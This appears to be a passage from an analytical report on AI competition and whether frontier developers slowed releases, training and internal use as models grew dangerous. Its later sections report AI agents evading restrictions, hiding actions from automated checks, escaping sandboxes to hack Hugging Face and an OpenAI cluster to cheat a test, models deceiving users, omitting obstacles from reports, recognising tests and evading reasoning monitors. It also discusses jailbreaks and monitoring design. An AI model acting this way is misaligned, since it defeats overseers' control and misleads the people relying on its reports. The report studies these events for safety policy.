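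Higher profits from AI can also raise the level of risk that firms will accept. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow by 4% a year, that keeping pace with safety research gives them 2%, and that the risk of disaster is constant once AI is ahead of safety. The firms are then better off keeping pace with safety research together only if that risk exceeds about 2% a year. If both growth rates double, the threshold rises to about 4%. For developers to become more cautious as AI improves, their fear of it must therefore grow faster than its value to them. Even then, fear for themselves would do little to prevent harms to third parties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms fall on them.

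### How shortcuts come to seem safe

Competition gives a developer a reason to take a shortcut, and if nothing goes wrong, the developer may stop seeing it as a shortcut. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of change the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance*, a post by her publisher, the University of Chicago Press, describes it as a drift in which people slowly reclassify what was "not okay" as "okay."

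Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. According to Hond's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), NASA knew that the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had a flaw. Engineers examined the seals after each flight and tried to fix the problem, but because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the flaw as an acceptable risk. Before the last flight, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

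Vaughan found that NASA had followed its own decision-making process consistently, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. This is a worrying precedent for safety frameworks, because a company could follow its written procedure at every release while gradually accepting more risk.

A run of safe releases is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a shortcut has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time, ten releases will still all go well about 60% of the time. The evidence is even weaker for AI, because each new model is more capable than the ones already released.

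The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He worries that companies are growing used to trusting unreliable model outputs, and Willison shares this concern in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. One known weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about it before it caused serious economic harm.

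According to AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), Vaughan blamed pressure to launch, secrecy between parts of NASA, and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results. A developer with no rivals could have the last two problems, so ending competition would not fix them.

Accidents can reverse the drift. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* gives the example of the Apollo 1 fire, after which NASA stopped, redesigned the spacecraft and changed how it treated safety concerns, even though the Soviet Union was pursuing its own Moon program. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in is a smaller example. But the lesson may not last. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and the investigators' findings resembled those on Challenger.

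### What people in the industry say about the race

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has warned about competition for years. He told Axios (2025) that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race, and he has said that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. At Stanford's business school in June 2026, he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and said he worried about a race to the bottom among the top labs (Stanford GSB, 2026).

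Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, wrote that developers were "locked in" a commercial and geopolitical race, and that their progress was outpacing their understanding. He also predicted that AI's impact would be perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He evidently sees both the danger and the potential rewards, and his company is still competing. He wants a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

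Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, puts more of the blame for the race on the companies themselves. He told Axios that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. In his view all the labs give in to the incentives, and Anthropic is perhaps the most striking case because it talked most about safety. In July 2026, the institute reported that four leading developers had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quoted him as saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff."

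The broadest testimony comes from current employees of these companies, more than 1,200 of whom signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The statement called for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that developers had to coordinate to survive it.

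Departing staff describe carelessness, but they do not always blame competition for it. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and had also worked at OpenAI, was worried about unsafe development practices and about people underestimating what AI can do. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, named Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, as the colleague who agreed with him. Coxon's worry that people underestimate AI fits Sutskever's explanation at least as well as it fits competition.

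All this is good evidence that people at frontier developers feel pressure from competitors, but weaker evidence of what that pressure has made them do. Blaming the race also gives an executive an excuse for going fast, and the July statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Fudenberg and Koh mention that critics suspect another motive, since government limits could protect the companies already in the lead.

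### Can a careful company win?

In the racing model, precautions only set a team back. If careful companies attract customers and recruits, as Amodei argues in his account of the Race to the Top, they regain some of the lost ground. Regaining a third of it would be equivalent to raising µ from 1.5 to 2.25. In the example with two teams and full enmity, where each team knows only its own capability, that would cut the risk of disaster from 50% to about 26%.

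Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department offers some evidence that a developer can lose a very large customer to a rival by keeping limits on how its models are used. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. But Anthropic also gained many small customers, and Axios reported that it rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days that followed.

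Anthropic's wider success also counts against the idea that a cautious developer cannot survive commercially. It had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's July index, although that was only a C+. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real."

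It is hard to tell whether Anthropic is ahead partly because it is careful, or whether being ahead allows it to be more careful, as the racing model predicts. Only the second explanation implies that the company would become less careful if a rival caught up.

The App Store episode is also an unusually favorable case because the quarrel with the Pentagon was public. Customers would probably not notice an extra month of testing on an unreleased model.

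## Are new models released more cautiously after a capability jump?

Outsiders can check release dates more easily than months of private testing, so releases are the longest public record of how developers respond to a capability jump. The record begins in 2019 with a language model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop today.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs while staying more or less on topic. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it released only a 124-million-parameter version. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies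 and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI spent part of that time on research with four outside institutions, which could study the unreleased model. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles, though a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute then showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

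OpenAI released the full model anyway. In November it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It also cited a survey in which readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. But the version before that had scored 6.07. A developer that compares each model only with the last one can gradually accept more risk, as Vaughan found NASA had done.

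The delay also achieved less because other groups were building similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large, and two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-size model that month. OpenAI still waited until November, saying it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release, and those last months were more useful for practicing staged release than for preventing misuse.

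Some researchers thought OpenAI's caution was overblown. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." His institute had also held back the larger versions of a similar model. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, replied that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

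In a March 2025 statement on its approach to safety, OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with caution out of proportion to the model's abilities because it then believed AGI would arrive at a single moment. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release but had since left the company, objected that the staged release was an early case of the gradual deployment OpenAI now favored. He argued that the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 2019, even if an immediate release would probably have been fine.

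Brundage's distinction is fair. The full model caused no known disaster, so fears about GPT-2 itself were probably exaggerated. But the public also lost very little by waiting nine months for the largest version.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. In OpenAI's tests, people trying to tell its short news articles from human ones were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. OpenAI never published the weights. Customers used the model through an interface to OpenAI's computers, which let the company watch for abuse and cut off abusers. New customers had to join a waiting list until November 2021.

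Offering access only through an interface was a much stronger restriction than the one on GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence that capability jumps lead to more cautious releases. The interface also let OpenAI charge for every use, and the company said revenue was one of its reasons. It has kept the weights of its most capable models private ever since, whether or not it had safety concerns about a particular model.

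In a 2022 account of what it had learned, OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3 through the interface. It had worried most about organized disinformation, but it also caught people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

OpenAI kept all of GPT-4 from the public while it tested for particular dangers. The company worked on the model's safety for more than six months after training it and hired over 50 outside experts to look for problems, including whether it would help users with weapons and cyberattacks. A team that later became METR tested GPT-4 and found that it was not effective at copying itself and gathering resources without human help. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. It launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, although Microsoft had already been running a version in Bing for about five weeks.

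### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Over the previous few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos Preview could also exploit the flaws it found. For example, it combined several in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

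Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's program for offering the model to a limited group. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. It also published a 244-page system card, which according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* was its first for a model it did not sell commercially.

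Glasswing differed from the GPT-2 release in two ways. First, it gave the people who could fix the flaws a head start. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long, so keeping the model private would have left the flaws in place for others to find. Second, Anthropic made wider release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a weaker Opus model. OpenAI had mostly waited to see whether people misused the smaller versions of GPT-2.

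Anthropic said that defending the world's software might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months. A general release after nine weeks could therefore come long before defenders had finished.

### Was Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic feared?

Skeptics doubted Anthropic's account partly because they could not test the model themselves. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted an expert who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that Anthropic had not made clear how much humans had helped to find the flaws. The podcast host Rob Wiblin presented Mythos as alarming in a video, but later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%.

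The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran an early outside test of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was a step up from earlier ones and did much better in simulated attacks with many steps. However, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Quinn pointed out, and that was a large part of what people wanted to know.

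The most thorough review was *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress. Its main point is that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but the evidence that it was much better at finding them was weaker.

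To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some skeptics had argued that the two models were about equally good and that the release of GPT-5.5 had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that several early comparisons had used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

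Epoch AI had no good benchmark for how well models find flaws, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations reported. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even small public models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

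The case of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, supports the skeptics. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new setup was any better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that models of this kind, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

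This evidence supports Anthropic's decision fairly well. If older models could already find many flaws, attackers still lacked a model that could reliably turn them into working attacks, and Epoch AI found the clearest jump in that ability. It concluded that if these abilities became widely available, defenders would need to repair software much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

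There is also some dispute over whether Mythos Preview was a jump. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model's overall abilities were about what one would expect given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become frightening.

### How Anthropic ended the restriction

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Organizations that already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5 used classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detected a request that involved hacking, most topics in biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

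Anthropic published some evidence that these safeguards worked. With them on, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. Anthropic also invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and they didn't find one in more than 1,000 hours. But AISI had made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic conceded that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people before they used them widely. To help catch them, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days.

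Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, attributed the timing largely to greater confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier.

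Anthropic met the condition it had set in April, and the first safeguards were strict enough to annoy customers. The company had chosen broader safeguards over a longer delay, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. After the launch, it suspended and later restored access to both models.

Anthropic kept restricting help with hacking after it lifted the restriction on the model itself. In October it set up three levels of access that security professionals could apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access. This let more people use the stronger abilities, but they still had to qualify.

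### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra to do more safety testing. On September 3, it announced that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and began releasing it the same day. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organizations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it "in the coming days." OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

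Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the rollout to Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. In both cases, partners got access before the general release, but Anthropic's had nine weeks to repair their software and OpenAI's had only days. A few days gives defenders little time to find and fix flaws and distribute the patches. OpenAI may have thought its safeguards made a longer head start unnecessary.

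OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra widely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes checks on whether the model obeyed restrictions, deceived users or behaved differently under observation, as well as alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, a safety organization.

The next case was stricter. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help.

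The model's greater persistence may explain both its improvement and its unauthorized behavior. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported Jain's explanation that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Persistence makes an AI agent more useful, but also more likely to work around a rule that blocks its task.

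This is one of the best cases for the caution hypothesis, since OpenAI gave up a planned product because of what it saw in its own tests. But caution was not the only possible motive. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over earlier incidents. A model that lies to customers and goes beyond their instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a business reason to hold it back.

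The decision applied to one model and did not halt the series. On October 26 OpenAI published a system card for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests for some of the same faults, including deceiving users and ignoring warnings. On November 5 the company offered GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work, to a select group of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) cites OpenAI's result that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

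OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that developers and paying users of ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex all got access the same day. Although the model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did not start with a limited release as it had for GPT-6 Astra. The new model again reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and was the first OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

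The safeguards were tighter, however. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that stricter cybersecurity safeguards might hinder some legitimate research. OpenAI called its safeguards for the model its strongest yet.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the model was worse at resisting jailbreaks, and adjusted which requests the model refused. Mowshowitz argued that similar alignment scores mean a developer is falling behind, because alignment gets harder as models become more capable.

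These results suggest that OpenAI's standard for release was roughly that a new model behave as well as the one it already sold. That standard would block GPT-6.1 Astra if it behaved clearly worse, but it would not require a more powerful model to behave better. The GPT-2 decision had the same weakness, because OpenAI was reassured by a small difference between one version and the next.

### Shorter delays, narrower restrictions

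The table compares the cases. The lengths are approximate, and they start from different points because developers disclosed different dates.

| Model | Main concern | What the developer withheld | How long | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Convincing fake text | Larger versions, from everyone except research partners | 9 months from announcement | OpenAI completed its planned stages and saw no strong evidence of misuse |
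| GPT-3 (2020) | Misuse of more convincing text | Weights, from the public; access, from people on the waiting list | Weights: permanently; waiting list: 17 months | OpenAI opened the interface to new customers |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Several kinds of misuse, and ability to act alone | The whole model, from the public | More than 6 months after training, but less for Bing | OpenAI finished its tests and refusal training |
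| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Finding and exploiting software flaws | The whole model, from all but about 50 organizations | 9 weeks, until a similar model came out | Anthropic built new classifiers |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Hacking, biology and chemistry | Answers on those topics, from general users | No fixed end | Vetted users can apply for more access |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Hacking | The model, from most users; its strongest hacking abilities, from all but trusted testers | Model: weeks of extra testing, then days; hacking abilities: no fixed end | OpenAI finished its extra tests |
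| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Deception and exceeding instructions | The whole model, from the public | Never released | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 7 weeks later |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Hacking and AI self-improvement | Some help with cybersecurity, from general users | No limited first stage | Does not apply |

Delays in releasing whole models have become much shorter. The public waited nine months for the largest GPT-2, about nine weeks for a model like Mythos Preview, and days for GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI began releasing it. Developers have therefore not simply waited longer as their models became more dangerous.

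The later delay was shorter partly because AI development now moves faster. Nine weeks in 2026 may cover as much progress as many months did in 2019, so the shorter delay was less of a retreat from caution than it looks. However, some of the work done during a delay speeds up less than the rest. AI can help find and fix a flaw, but hospitals and power companies still have to install the fix.

Restrictions on particular abilities now last longer. Ordinary users of Fable still cannot get the hacking help that Anthropic first withheld in April, and OpenAI offers its strongest hacking abilities only to approved customers. In 2019 OpenAI had no practical way to publish GPT-2 while blocking only its use for propaganda. Once developers kept the weights and ran the models themselves, they could let the public use a model while classifiers blocked some of its abilities.

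If the classifiers work, this is an improvement, because it protects the public for longer than a nine-week delay and withholds less from them. But it makes safety depend on software that has to withstand constant attack, whereas outsiders cannot jailbreak a model they cannot reach. It also works only for dangers confined to recognizable topics. A classifier can look for questions about computer viruses, but deception can appear in any task, which may be why OpenAI withheld all of GPT-6.1 Astra.

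Well-known restrictions also make developers look more cautious than they are. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the trend in hacking too, but OpenAI released it without a delay comparable to Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.5's jump was probably smaller, which fits the idea that larger jumps lead to more caution. But the estimates of the two jumps overlap, and the models came from different companies, which may have different release practices.

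OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. The requirements may well delay individual models, but OpenAI still released two flagship models within 11 weeks, along with several others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results at a lower cost.

### From guessed to measured danger

Developers' reasons for restricting models have become much more concrete. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it was guessing how people might use convincing text, and it gathered most of its evidence afterward. It tested GPT-4 for specific abilities before release. By April 2026, Anthropic had working attacks on real software, and by September, OpenAI had seen GPT-6.1 Astra deceive people and exceed its instructions.

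The change is not complete, since OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August over an ability it had not yet shown the model had. This was a sensible response to uncertainty. Developers can also measure what a model can do far better than they can predict how much harm will follow. Epoch AI could estimate how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but nobody knows how many attacks would have followed a release without safeguards, because there was no such release.

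Measured danger is a better reason to restrict a release, and relying on it makes false alarms like GPT-2 less likely. But a developer can measure the danger only after building the model, and restricting release does not protect against theft or accidents while the company's own staff are using it.

The approach also depends on tests that can still detect the danger. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its developer may release it with more confidence than if it had not tested the model at all.

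## Have developers slowed training or internal use?

To reduce the risk of pre-release accidents, a developer has to slow training or limit internal use. In a race, this sets a developer back more than a late release does, because it can also delay every later model. Developers did very little of either before 2026, even when thousands of people publicly asked them to.

### The pause letter of 2023

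In March 2023, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments." Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. The letter eventually received more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

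No major developer agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an early draft of the letter. He did not endorse the pause, and he thought the letter lacked technical detail about where one was needed. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk founded the AI company xAI that year, and it released its first model in November.

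GPT-4 was a large capability jump, so this response counts against the caution hypothesis. Amodei later argued that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from a pause, which could explain the response. This explanation is more credible because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down more than once in 2026, once their models had become dangerous.

| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued | How long |
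|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July 2026 | Staff use of one long-running model | Use of other models | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Work on Astra that lacked new security controls | Work on Astra that had them | Until each kind of work met the controls |
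| Anthropic, summer | Some higher-risk reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tests; new product features | Other training | Until teams met security criteria |
| OpenAI, from September 20 | Training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Work on existing models | At least six weeks |

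### A model that kept trying

The earliest of these slowdowns involved an OpenAI model trained to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026, the company announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited number of staff began to use the model.

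Earlier models had usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one looked for ways around it. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The task's instructions called for publishing them on a public website, so the model spent an hour getting past its restrictions and published the results there. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised its actions from an automated check. OpenAI had not found this behavior in its tests before deployment.

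OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and it added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. The company rated everything they missed as low severity, including a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access.

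This case fits the caution hypothesis well. OpenAI knew that the model was unusually powerful, so it gave few people access, monitored what happened, and stopped when it saw problems. When it published its account on July 20, it was already investigating a much more serious problem with a different model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In May and June OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. It describes one of them, Internal Model 1, as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents running on these models had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other, but some found ways to do both.

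An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage that the agents caused on July 4 never learned how significant it was. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests, but the agents had a new message board by July 8.

The test at the center of the incident asked agents to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve a task looked for answers elsewhere. From July 10, they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services. They then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full control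 of one of its research clusters.

One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized," but the attack went ahead. The attack was also pointless, because most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's scoring software would accept, but they believed the software would also check how they had found those answers.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate at its offices for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026; Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours, they worked out a way to cheat on the entire test, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. A Spanish-language summary, *Investigación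 sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, adds that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff began investigating suspicious activity on the company's network on July 19 and linked the agents to the break-in the next day.

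### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI had monitors that could read a model's reasoning and flag dangerous behavior, but it was not running them on the model that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI gave a compatible account in August, saying it had concentrated its monitoring on the models its staff used and on its main reinforcement learning runs because it considered those the riskiest.

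OpenAI acted as the caution hypothesis predicts, taking more care with the models it believed to be powerful. It restricted and monitored the model that had solved a famous math problem, and left a less celebrated research model unmonitored. But developers can underestimate a model, which then gets the weakest safeguards, and they may not discover the mistake until the model has done some harm.

Testing adds to this problem because developers often turn off some safeguards for it, as OpenAI did in July. A model may therefore have the fewest restrictions just when the company knows least about it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the stronger safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

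Monitoring would probably have helped. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to Internal Model 1, it found that as training went on, the agents probed their restrictions more often and unauthorized messages became more common. However, OpenAI had by then improved its monitors with the incident in mind, so the monitors it had in May might have missed some of these signs. The late-May warning also shows that detecting a problem is not enough if the people who see it cannot get the right managers to understand it.

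### The August pauses

Immediately after discovering its role in the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume under tighter controls. On August 18, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning without giving the dates. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause was in July, so the public may have learned of it only after it ended.

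OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because the model might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this on August 7, after a few days of tests, and said it had reached that conclusion the night before. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, so the company was responding to what the model might be able to do. It paused work on Astra that lacked OpenAI's new security controls and required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

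Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first by a leading developer because of what its own AI could do. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, but its staff were already using the model. OpenAI's decision went further in one respect, since it interrupted a model's development and not just its release.

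Much of OpenAI's research continued in August. The company moved its safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, and it tested its safeguards on smaller training runs before restarting the largest one. But Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal."

OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but the only figure it gave was the roughly 20% for monitoring. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine," which overstates it, because the 20% is relative to the computing power used to run the monitored models, not OpenAI's total. If running those models took half of the total, monitoring them would take another 10%. That is still a large, ongoing use of computing power, which a rival that skipped monitoring could put into research.

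The new monitoring works in stages:

1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a word or piece of a word.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors picking up the activity.
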